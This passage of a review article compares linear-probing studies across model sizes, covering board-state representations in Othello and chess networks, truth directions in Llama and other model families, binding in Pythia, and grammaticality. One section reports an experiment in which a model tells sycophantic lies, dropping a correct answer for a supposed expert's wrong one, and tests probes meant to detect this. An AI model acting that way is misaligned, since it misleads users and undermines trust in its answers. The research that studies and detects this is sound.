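| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 1.9 |
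| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 0.3 |

The black/white score hardly changes across layers, so no layer converts ownership into colour. The mine/yours score starts high and improves with each layer up to the sixth. Hazineh and colleagues found that the first layer scored about the same whether the network had one, four or eight layers. One layer is therefore enough to produce a linear code of the board with about 91% accuracy. This is well above Garg's floor of 0.81, so even the one-layer code probably reflects some of the flips, although the two studies used different test games.

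Much of the 91% accuracy comes from telling empty squares from occupied ones, the easiest part of the task. Nanda and colleagues could do this with 98.9% accuracy halfway through the first layer, as soon as the attention heads had collected the earlier moves. If nearly all the first-layer probe's errors concern occupied squares, it assigns roughly one disc in six to the wrong player. Most of these errors disappear in later layers. At a 90% accuracy threshold, the board would count as decodable at every depth, but at 95% it would become decodable somewhere between one layer and four.

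Interventions gave a different result. Hazineh and colleagues took positions with two possible next moves and continued the game with one of them. They then altered the activation at a single layer so that the probe would decode the board that the other move would have produced. If the network uses this information, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after the other move. In the eight-layer network, the intervention worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, where the probe was most accurate. It had little effect in one-layer networks, but a network with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer one.

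Hazineh and colleagues conclude that only deep networks use the linearly decodable board to choose moves. The evidence is fairly thin, since they averaged over 50 games and compared only a few networks. Where the intervention is made may matter as much as the network's depth. In a one-layer network, the altered activation goes straight to the final matrix, which turns it into a score for each move. Whether a move is legal depends on a combination of squares, such as an empty one, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's own. A weighted sum cannot detect such combinations, so changing the board at that point is unlikely to change the moves correctly. This would also explain the failed interventions in the last two layers of the deeper network.

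Work on individual neurons supports this explanation. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used short decision trees to predict when each neuron of the eight-layer network is active. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well. Some of these neurons are active when a certain move is legal along a certain diagonal. The first five layers appear to build up a representation of the board, which the next two use to find legal moves.

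Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such pattern and tested the 48 squares outside the centre. The probability of the legal move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of cases where another pattern did. The neurons therefore affect the moves as their descriptions predict. However, the move usually kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

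The legality of a move also becomes linearly decodable. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on activations after layer 5, and the probes separated legal from illegal moves. The probes also distinguished three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied squares, those that trap nothing, and those that only the opponent could legally make. Cao, Hindupur and Ba have not yet tested whether pushing the activation along these directions changes the network's moves.

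Even the eight-layer network does not depend on its internal representation of the board in every position. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most of the board is full by then and many of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the change. The network may therefore combine several methods, and a shallow network could use only the simpler ones.

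### Much larger networks on the same game

Othello-GPT is tiny for a language model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the same games, from the smallest GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. With only 20,000 games, larger versions of each model made fewer errors than smaller ones. In some comparisons, the amount of data mattered more than model size. With 2 million games and no earlier training on text, the error rate was 10.4% for GPT-2 and 10.2% for Llama 2.

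Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by fitting a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. On random games, the mapped activations had a cosine similarity of 74% to 93% with the second model's actual activations. Yuan and Søgaard consider this strong evidence that different models learn the same board.

The comparison is weak evidence about onsets because it did not include linear probes for the squares at each size. The aligned models had learned from only 20,000 games, and such models still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on random games. Two networks that receive the same list of moves may also have similar activations without representing the board well. The final layer is also a poor place to look for the board, because changing the board representation there did not affect the moves chosen by Hazineh and colleagues' networks.

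### Human games and chess

The version of Othello-GPT trained on human games has the same size and architecture as the one trained on random games, but the board state is much harder to decode from it. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was wrong about at least 9.4% of squares, and the network chose an illegal move in 5.17% of positions. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda and colleagues' linear method also gave poor results on this version. The difference between the two versions must therefore come from training.

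The network trained on human games may lack a consistent representation of the board for a probe to decode. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which such a network accepted a move after one sequence of moves but rejected it after a different sequence that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid.

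Karvonen suspected that the problem was the small number of human games, and tested this with chess, for which far more are available. He trained an eight-layer and a sixteen-layer network, both with a width of 512, on 16 million human games. The input was ordinary chess notation, one character at a time. Linear probes then classified each square into one of 13 states: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece in either colour. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on chess networks, too, succeeded with mine/yours labels and failed with white/black ones.

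| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Squares classified correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Same, on an untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Legal moves after deleting a piece from the board only | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Legal moves after deleting it from the activations too | 90.4% | 92.0% |

For the intervention, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the piece's direction from the activations. He then checked whether the network's new moves were legal on a board without that piece. Both networks passed the reading and intervention tests, and doubling the depth made little difference. Evidently, a network trained on human games can represent the board linearly when there are enough games.

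Depth affected which layers the board could be read from. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the eight-layer chess network, but didn't reach the same level until layer 12 in the sixteen-layer one. In Othello, first-layer accuracy was about the same in networks of different depths. Anyone who compared the two chess networks only at layer 6 would decode the board less accurately from the larger one, and might conclude that the concept becomes harder to decode with size.

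Results from chess also limit what we can conclude from the one-layer Othello network. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports that linear probes find very little information about the board after the first layer of a chess network. An Othello token names the square where a disc lands, whereas the chess move "Nf3" gives the knight's destination but not its starting square. The network has to work out the starting square from earlier moves, which probably takes several layers. The board might therefore not even be linearly decodable from a one-layer chess network.

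Karvonen also probed for player skill, which never appears on the board. Linear probes distinguished strong from weak players with 88.6% accuracy in the eight-layer network and 90.5% in the sixteen-layer one, compared with about 70% in untrained networks. He then added a steering vector for high skill and had the networks play a chess program at its weakest setting, starting after 20 random moves. Steering raised the win rate from 15.7% to 31.3% with eight layers and from 16.7% to 43.2% with sixteen. The probes decoded skill almost equally well in both networks, but steering improved the deeper one's play much more, possibly because it had more ability to draw on.

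## Truth and falsehood in language models of different sizes

Language models that can distinguish true statements from false ones cost far more to train than board-game networks, so researchers mostly work with the two or three sizes that a company has released. The claim that truth becomes linearly decodable as models get larger comes from Marks and Tegmark's study of one family, Meta's Llama 2, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B).

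### Statements that separate truth from plausibility

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements simple enough for the models to understand, so that a probe would not fail just because a model didn't understand them. Each of their main datasets uses one template, with statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" or the false "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". For the false city statements, they drew wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones. Otherwise a probe might have learned that statements ending in "China" are usually true. They also negated statements with "not", joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or", and compared number words, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

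The table shows how strongly negation reverses the link between truth and plausibility. Each value is the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70B model assigns to its text.

| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

To find out where in the model to look for truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the statement was true. They then replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". Replacing activations on the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect in the middle layers, so they took their activations from there, using layer 15 in the 13B model.

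The 7B and 13B models collect information about the whole statement at its full stop. The 70B model does this for statements about cities but not for statements about translations, so comparing the three models at the full stop may miss some of what the largest one represents.

### Principal components at three sizes

Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It doesn't use the true/false labels, so if true and false statements form separate clusters in the plot, truth must be related to a large part of the variation.

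In plots combining "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the 7B model's statements clustered by surface wording, for example by whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones within each set, but in opposite directions for the two sets. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along a direction common to both sets.

We would expect the 13B pattern if the model mainly represents whether the first number is bigger than the second. When the first number is bigger, a "larger than" statement is true and a "smaller than" statement is false. To work out whether a statement is true, the model therefore has to combine this comparison with the word "larger" or "smaller", which is an exclusive-or problem like converting disc ownership into colour in Othello.

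A concept can have a direction of its own and still account for too little of the variation to appear in the first two components, so the plots cannot show that a common truth direction first appears somewhere between 13B and 70B. The 13B model already seems to have one. When Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes on both sets of number statements, the probes classified the translations with over 95% accuracy in both the 13B and 70B models. The probes had found a direction shared by truth about numbers and truth about Spanish words, even though the 13B plot of the number statements didn't show one. The 7B plot likewise shows only that wording varies more than truth does, so that model could still represent truth.

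### Truth and close association

City statements and their negations show a similar conflict. Marks and Tegmark explain it with two features, truth and a second that might be "close association", which is strong for "Beijing" and "China" and weak for "Beijing" and "Canada". Close association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements can use either feature, since both separate the true statements from the false ones.

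Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found that two earlier kinds of truth probe failed to generalise in very basic ways, including to statements with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the explanation into a formula. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones, as close association would.

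The formula shows when a probe will transfer to negated statements. In plain statements, the difference in means between true and false is proportional to t_G + t_P. In negated statements, it is proportional to t_G − t_P. If we measure each activation from the average for its own kind of statement, a probe trained on plain statements gives a true negated statement a score of

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

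and gives a false one the same score with the opposite sign. So transfer succeeds if t_G is longer than t_P. If it is shorter, the probe ranks the negated statements in reverse.

A gradual change in the length of t_G can therefore make transfer switch from failing to succeeding. Suppose t_P has length 2, t_G is perpendicular to it, and every reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the AUROC as t_G grows.

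| Length of t_G | Trained and tested on plain | Trained on plain, tested on negated | Trained and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >0.99 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | >0.99 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 2 | >0.99 | 0.50 | >0.99 |
| 2.5 | >0.99 | 0.84 | >0.99 |
| 3 | >0.99 | 0.98 | >0.99 |

In the top row, the probe trained on plain statements puts almost every negated pair in the wrong order, even though the activation already contains a usable truth direction. A probe trained on both kinds of statement finds that direction because t_P cancels out when the two kinds are averaged. If larger models had longer general truth directions, a study that tested only transfer from plain to negated statements would report a sharp onset, even though a probe trained on both kinds could decode truth in the smaller models too.

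Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions on all but one topic and tested them on the remaining topic. The AUROC was close to 1 along t_G for both plain and negated statements, but along t_P it was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The two directions accounted for over 60% of the variation related to truth. Adding statements with "and" or "or", or German translations, did not reveal a third important direction.

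Bürger and colleagues found this structure in Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 27B. Three of these models are about the size of Llama 2 7B, so a general truth direction does not require 13 billion parameters. They did not test Llama 2 7B itself or any model larger than 27B.

### Transfer between kinds of statement

Marks and Tegmark's main evidence about size comes from training probes on one or two datasets and testing them on all the others. They used logistic regression, the difference in means, and contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels and looks for a direction that separates each statement from its opposite.

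Probes transferred better in the larger models, and generally well in the 13B and 70B models. The difference in means did worse than the other two methods in the 7B model but about as well in the larger ones, possibly because other features account for more of the difference between the averages in the 7B model.

The transfer from number statements to translations is the most convincing result, because the two sets share almost no words and Garg's wording-only classifier did no better than chance on this transfer. Plausibility can't explain all the transfer results either, because Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on sets where truth and plausibility conflict.

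Adding opposite statements to the training data also improved transfer, as the formula predicts. For probes trained on cities, most of the gain was on negated translations. For probes trained on "larger than" statements, adding "smaller than" statements improved average transfer to the other datasets, although none of them is about numbers.

These comparisons have the advantage of using models from one family, but they include only three models. The largest has more than five times as many parameters as the middle one, which has nearly twice as many as the smallest. Three models are too few to show whether the improvement is a steady trend or a jump.

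### Interventions at 13B and 70B

In the intervention test, the models had to label translations as true or false after seeing two labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Call the average of this difference D⁺ for true statements and D⁻ for false ones. They then added a truth direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and measured the new average, D*. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The normalized indirect effect is

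NIE = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

If the average is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.4, the NIE is (0.4 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.8. The reverse intervention subtracts the direction from true statements and swaps D⁺ and D⁻ in the formula. An NIE above 1 then means that the model labels the altered true statements "FALSE" more confidently than it does unaltered false statements.

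In the table, the first figure in each pair is for making false statements look true and the second is for making true statements look false.

| Training data | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
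| Cities, plain and negated | Difference in means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely or unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
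| Likely or unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The 13B model has a truth direction that strongly affects its answers, but logistic regression doesn't find it. With logistic regression, interventions work far better in the 70B model, so using only this method could make the truth direction seem to have little effect at 13B and a large one at 70B. With the difference in means, most of that gap disappears. Directions found on city statements work slightly better in the 13B model, and only the directions from the combined number statements improve greatly with size.

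Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations but, puzzlingly, made the interventions weaker in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark don't explain why. The 70B results may understate the effect of truth directions, because Marks and Tegmark tested the interventions on translations, where the largest model doesn't gather its information at the full stop.

These experiments provide good evidence that truth directions affect answers at 13B and above. They cannot show that the effect begins at a particular size, because that would require a failure at a smaller size, and they include no intervention results for the 7B model.

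### Negation in more models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the negation test on more models. For each of six topics (animals, cities, chemical elements, inventors, Spanish words and assorted scientific facts), they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

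| Model | Topics that transferred, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 |

The Llama 2 results agree with Marks and Tegmark's, since transfer improves from 7B to 13B. But the table shows an equally large difference between models of nearly the same size. Llama 2 7B fails on every topic, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each succeed on four, as many as Llama 2 13B. The 7B and 8B models differ much more in training than in size. Bao and colleagues therefore describe transfer as improving with general capability, as measured by standard benchmarks.

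An AUROC just above 0.5 is a very low threshold. If each topic's result were a coin toss, a model would pass at least four of the six topics about a third of the time and fail all six once in 64 tries. These figures are rough because the topics are probably not independent. Still, by this count, Llama 2 7B's failure on all six topics is harder to attribute to chance than the larger model's success on four.

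An AUROC below 0.5 also doesn't show that the concept is missing. If truth had no effect on the activations, Llama 2 7B should have passed about half the topics by chance. It failed all of them, which suggests that the probes usually ranked false negated statements above true ones, as they do in the top rows of the table for t_G. In that case, the activations would differ between true and false statements among both affirmative and negated statements, and a probe trained on both kinds might work.

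Bao and colleagues also report a measurement that seems to contradict this but may not. They divided the distance between the averages for true and false statements by the spread within each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio peaked clearly in the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B, it peaked only for Spanish words, and the other topics showed little separation. They suggest that the smaller model represents truth separately for different topics. However, each topic's curve covers both plain and negated statements, and if these are pooled, a feature like close association cancels out in the averages. A flat curve could therefore mean that the general truth direction is weak, even if plain statements alone are easy to classify.

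One of the four kinds of probe was nonlinear, and it failed on Llama 2 7B too. This doesn't show whether truth is encoded nonlinearly or absent there, because a nonlinear probe trained only on plain statements can rely on close association just as a linear one can. As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and tested probes on animal statements. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This rules out the raw words alone as the source of the probes' success, at least for that topic and model.

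Bao and colleagues use their results to question Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion. They argue that the earlier probes failed because the model did not represent truth consistently, not because the probes were too weak. According to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of Levinstein and Herrmann's work, their results came from LLaMA 30B, which is a generation older than Llama 2 13B but has more than twice as many parameters. If size were all that mattered, it should have been at least as easy to probe. The two studies used different training statements and probing methods, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives another reason not to equate capability with size.

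### How the result depends on the layer

In each model, Bao and colleagues probed only the layer with the highest ratio of separation to spread, which was layer 12 or 13 in the 7B, 8B and 13B models. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe at every layer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), using the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for their main results. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on new plain statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

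They also measured how much of the variation related to truth each of Bürger and colleagues' directions accounts for:

| Layer | General direction, t_G | Direction that reverses under negation, t_P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 10% | About 38% |
| 12 | About 33% | About 33% |

By layer 16, t_G accounts for more of the variation than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transition inside the model and is not a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark found a similar change in the 13B model. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for negated versions of those statements. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and line up in layers after that.

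This complicates comparisons between models. Bao and colleagues tested transfer in Llama 3.1 8B around the layer where the two directions are equally strong. The formula predicts an AUROC near 0.5 there, with some topics just above and others just below, so four successes out of six is unsurprising. The same model might have passed every topic a few layers later. Llama 2 7B might also do better in a later layer, since the transition could come later in a weaker model. However, Marks and Tegmark say their plots look much the same over a wide range of middle layers, although city statements and their negations were an exception.

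The most direct evidence against a general onset at 13B is that Poulis and colleagues ran the same experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and in all three models probes transferred well between plain city statements, negated ones and pairs joined with "and". Gemma 2 2B has 2.1 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Llama 2 7B.

The amount of work needed to decide whether a statement was true did limit transfer. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of about 0.82, so truth was decodable. But a probe trained on lists of two cities, which don't require real counting, scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Transfer to the harder counting statements was poor in all four models. If this transfer does begin at some model size, that size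 is above 9B parameters.

The truth direction can also change with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became nearly perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when it was added. Most of the size comparisons use statements without a question, so they may underestimate what small models represent when a task requires them to judge truth.

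### General and specific truth directions

A model may also have several truth directions, some of which work on more topics than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main experiments on models from 3B to 14B. The test statements covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In the 70B model, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

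They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, asked again after a supposed expert had stated a different answer, and counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases. But a probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it, so a shared direction existed that training on the narrower sets hadn't found.

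Ying and colleagues then separated general directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on all kinds of data, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. Each of the first five directions, which were orthogonal to one another, classified every kind of data well. After removing the more general directions, they still found others that worked on one kind of data and were close to chance on the rest. Bürger and colleagues had similarly found that after they removed t_G and t_P, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but no longer worked on other topics.

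A failed transfer therefore shows only that the probe didn't find a general truth direction, not that the model has none. This also applies to Llama 2 7B. A fairer comparison across sizes would train probes on many topics, with both plain and negated statements, and test them on a topic left out of training.

For sycophantic lies, size made little difference. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8B and 70B Llama models, and 0.59 and 0.62 respectively in the chat versions. Chat tuning lowered the score by 0.12 to 0.15, while the difference in size changed it by at most 0.03. Someone comparing a small chat model with a large base model could easily mistake the effect of tuning for an effect of size.

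Specific truth directions steered the 8B model better than the general one did. Ying and colleagues added each direction to one layer and measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities of a correct answer and a wrong one. Specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are far smaller than those in Marks and Tegmark's interventions, but Marks and Tegmark changed how a model labelled a statement it had just read, whereas Ying and colleagues tried to make a model favour the right answer to a question.

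Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that better transfer can't fully answer. They argue that probing methods like the ones they tested are unlikely to reveal a model's beliefs, even if it has any, because a probe may detect another property that correlates with truth in the data. Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with their simple statements. A larger model might represent common beliefs more consistently than a smaller one, which would produce the same transfer results. To settle this, researchers would need statements that most people get wrong but that the model has good grounds to judge correctly.

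### Which test shows an onset

Only the transfer test shows anything like an onset for truth, between 7B and 13B in Llama 2. Two studies found this onset using overlapping sets of statements, and both the base and chat versions of the 7B model failed the negation test. The Llama 2 results cover only one model size below the apparent onset and two above it. In Llama 3.1, Bao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and the smaller one already passed on most topics.

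The size at which a general truth direction appears also differs between model families. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three other families have one, and probes on Gemma 2 2B transfer to negated statements. The most likely explanation is that Llama 2 7B represents truth more weakly than features such as close association, at least in the layers researchers have probed. Its training may explain this as much as its size does. These studies compared finished models, so they can't show how truth encodings form during training. They also used at most a few thousand statements per topic, far fewer than the million labels that some larger studies use for their probes.

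The reading test shows no clear onset in this range of sizes. Probes can separate true from false statements about cities in models as small as 2B, so any onset of reading for such simple facts is probably at a smaller size. Both Llama 2 models that Marks and Tegmark tested passed the intervention test. Running the same intervention experiment on the 7B model, with directions found from both plain and negated statements, would show whether its truth direction is missing, unused or just hard to find.

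## Binding, grammaticality and deception across model sizes

The truth studies compared only two or three sizes per family. For several other concepts, researchers have applied one method to more sizes, and many used Pythia, a family of openly released models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Testing more sizes can show whether a concept has a floor, meaning a range of small sizes at which the probe does no better than its baseline.

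### Binding in the Pythia models

Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. If Anna will write the report and Ben will book the room, a reader has to remember who does what. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested this in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* with prompts that assign one-word tasks to six entities, continue with distracting text, and then ask for one entity's task. They drew the tasks from a pool of 25 and reassigned them in every prompt, so an entity's name gave no clue to its task.

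The linear probe chooses among the 25 tasks using the activation at the last token of the question. Guessing at random among all 25 would be right 4% of the time. A probe that can tell which six tasks are in the prompt, but not who has which, could guess among those six and be right 1/6 of the time, or about 17%, which gives a stricter baseline. An accuracy of 10% would therefore beat random guessing but would not be evidence of binding. With K entities, the stricter baseline is 1/K.

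By the end of training, the probes on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were at or barely above this baseline, while those on the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models reached accuracies of 0.65 to 0.71. Accuracy also rose significantly during training in the three larger models but not in the two smaller ones. The gain from 410M to 1B was about 50 percentage points, with almost no gain from 160M to 410M or from 1B to 6.9B. This is much closer to a sudden onset than anything in the truth studies.

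Pythia-1B has 16 layers and Pythia-410M has 24, so extra layers can't explain the jump. The 1B model's activations are twice as wide, which makes width a more likely cause than depth. But a wider network can also compute more in each layer, so the small models may never compute the binding, rather than storing it with too much interference. Nonlinear probes might help distinguish these cases, but Ravulapalli and Chadha used only linear ones.

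They caution that these probes all used a fixed middle layer, which may not be the best one at every size. When a second version of the experiment chose the layer on separate data, accuracy on Pythia-1.4B rose to 0.972. The floor seems to remain even with this change, since the steering experiments also chose layers on separate data, and accuracy on Pythia-410M stayed between 0.058 and 0.150 throughout training. The floor could still depend on the difficulty of the task, because a small model might manage two entities but not six.

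There is less evidence that the probes transfer. In one test, researchers scored a probe on the final layer of Pythia-1.4B using prompts that had new wording and that the model had answered wrongly. The probe identified the correct task in only 14% of them. The test was unusually hard, with about 20 training examples per task word, but the high accuracies may still depend on familiar wording.

### Steering towards the right task

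Ravulapalli and Chadha also used their probes to correct the model's answers. When the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector to the activation that pointed from the model's answer towards the probe's. The vector was half as long as the activation. For comparison, they also steered towards the correct task and in random directions. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each method corrected at three points in training.

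| Model | Training step | Towards the correct task | Towards the probe's choice | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

Steering with the probe can also make correct answers wrong. At step 8,000, steering slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8% in the 1.4B model and from 20.1% to 19.0% in the 6.9B model. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% in the 1.4B model and from 32.1% to 59.7% in the 6.9B model.

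The method works only if the probe picks the right task and the model responds to the added vector. The 1.4B model at step 8,000 already responded well when the researchers supplied the right task, so most of the failures may have come from the probe picking the wrong task. The researchers can't confirm this because they didn't record the probe's choice and the outcome together for each prompt.

Success with the correct task is also weak evidence that the model uses a representation of binding, because each direction represents a task word rather than the link between that word and an entity. Adding the direction for "budget" may just make "budget" a more likely next word, whoever the question is about. The steering table covers only models above the floor, so it can't show whether the intervention test also succeeds only above a certain model size.

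The paper also tests a second open family, OLMo-2. The probes ended at 2.33 times the baseline on the 1B model, 1.20 times on the 7B model and 1.58 times on the 13B model, although the 7B series covers only an early part of training. These results can't confirm a floor below 1B because they include no smaller model. The public release also omits the code that produced them, so nobody else can check how the probes' layers were chosen.

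### Grammaticality and the average of many onsets

A single concept such as binding can have a clear minimum model size, but grammaticality covers many rules, and a model may represent some of them and not others. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested 25 models from five families, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, on the 67 datasets of the BLiMP benchmark. Each dataset contains sentence pairs for one kind of grammatical contrast, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

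The researchers used the difference in means to find a direction from 1,600 sentences in a collection of examples from linguistics papers and a textbook. They then tested how well it transferred to BLiMP without retraining. They repeated the procedure with 100 random samples of training sentences and compared the results with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of the shuffled-label probes, by an average of at least 5 percentage points.

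Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%) for Pythia-14M and 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. Every model except Pythia-14M had at least 27 successes, and the success rate generally rose with size. The overall rate can rise smoothly even if each contrast becomes decodable suddenly, as in Guo and colleagues' toy model, so this trend doesn't establish that the representation of grammar improves gradually. The made-up accuracies below give an example with four contrasts and five models of increasing size.

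| Contrast | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pronouns | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Negation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Question order | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **55%** | **60%** | **65%** | **70%** |

The average rises by 5 points with each model, although no single contrast improves that steadily. The average would be the same if all four contrasts improved by 5 points with each model. Similarly, the share of successful datasets at a given model size is the fraction whose onsets lie below that size. If the onsets are spread evenly over a range of sizes on a logarithmic scale, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of model size over that range.

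We need the scores for each contrast at each size to tell sudden onsets from gradual improvement. In the table, two of Model 3's four contrasts are at 50% and two are at 70%, whereas with gradual improvement all four would be at 60%. Li and Kim report that accuracy on unsuccessful datasets is around 50% in all models, which fits sudden onsets. But accuracy on successful datasets also increases with size, so contrasts seem to keep improving after they pass the test. Even successful probes are not very accurate, averaging 66.6% on English sentences in five of the strongest models.

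Small models are sensitive to some grammatical errors that Li and Kim's probe can't find. All 25 models gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones more often than chance. To compare the probe with these probabilities fairly, Li and Kim also counted how often it gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher score. The probes did worse than the probabilities in the smallest models, by up to 13.4 points, but better in some larger models, by up to 6.9 points. The probe may have missed some errors in small models because it used only the final layer, or because the model handles each kind of error separately and has no direction common to all of them.

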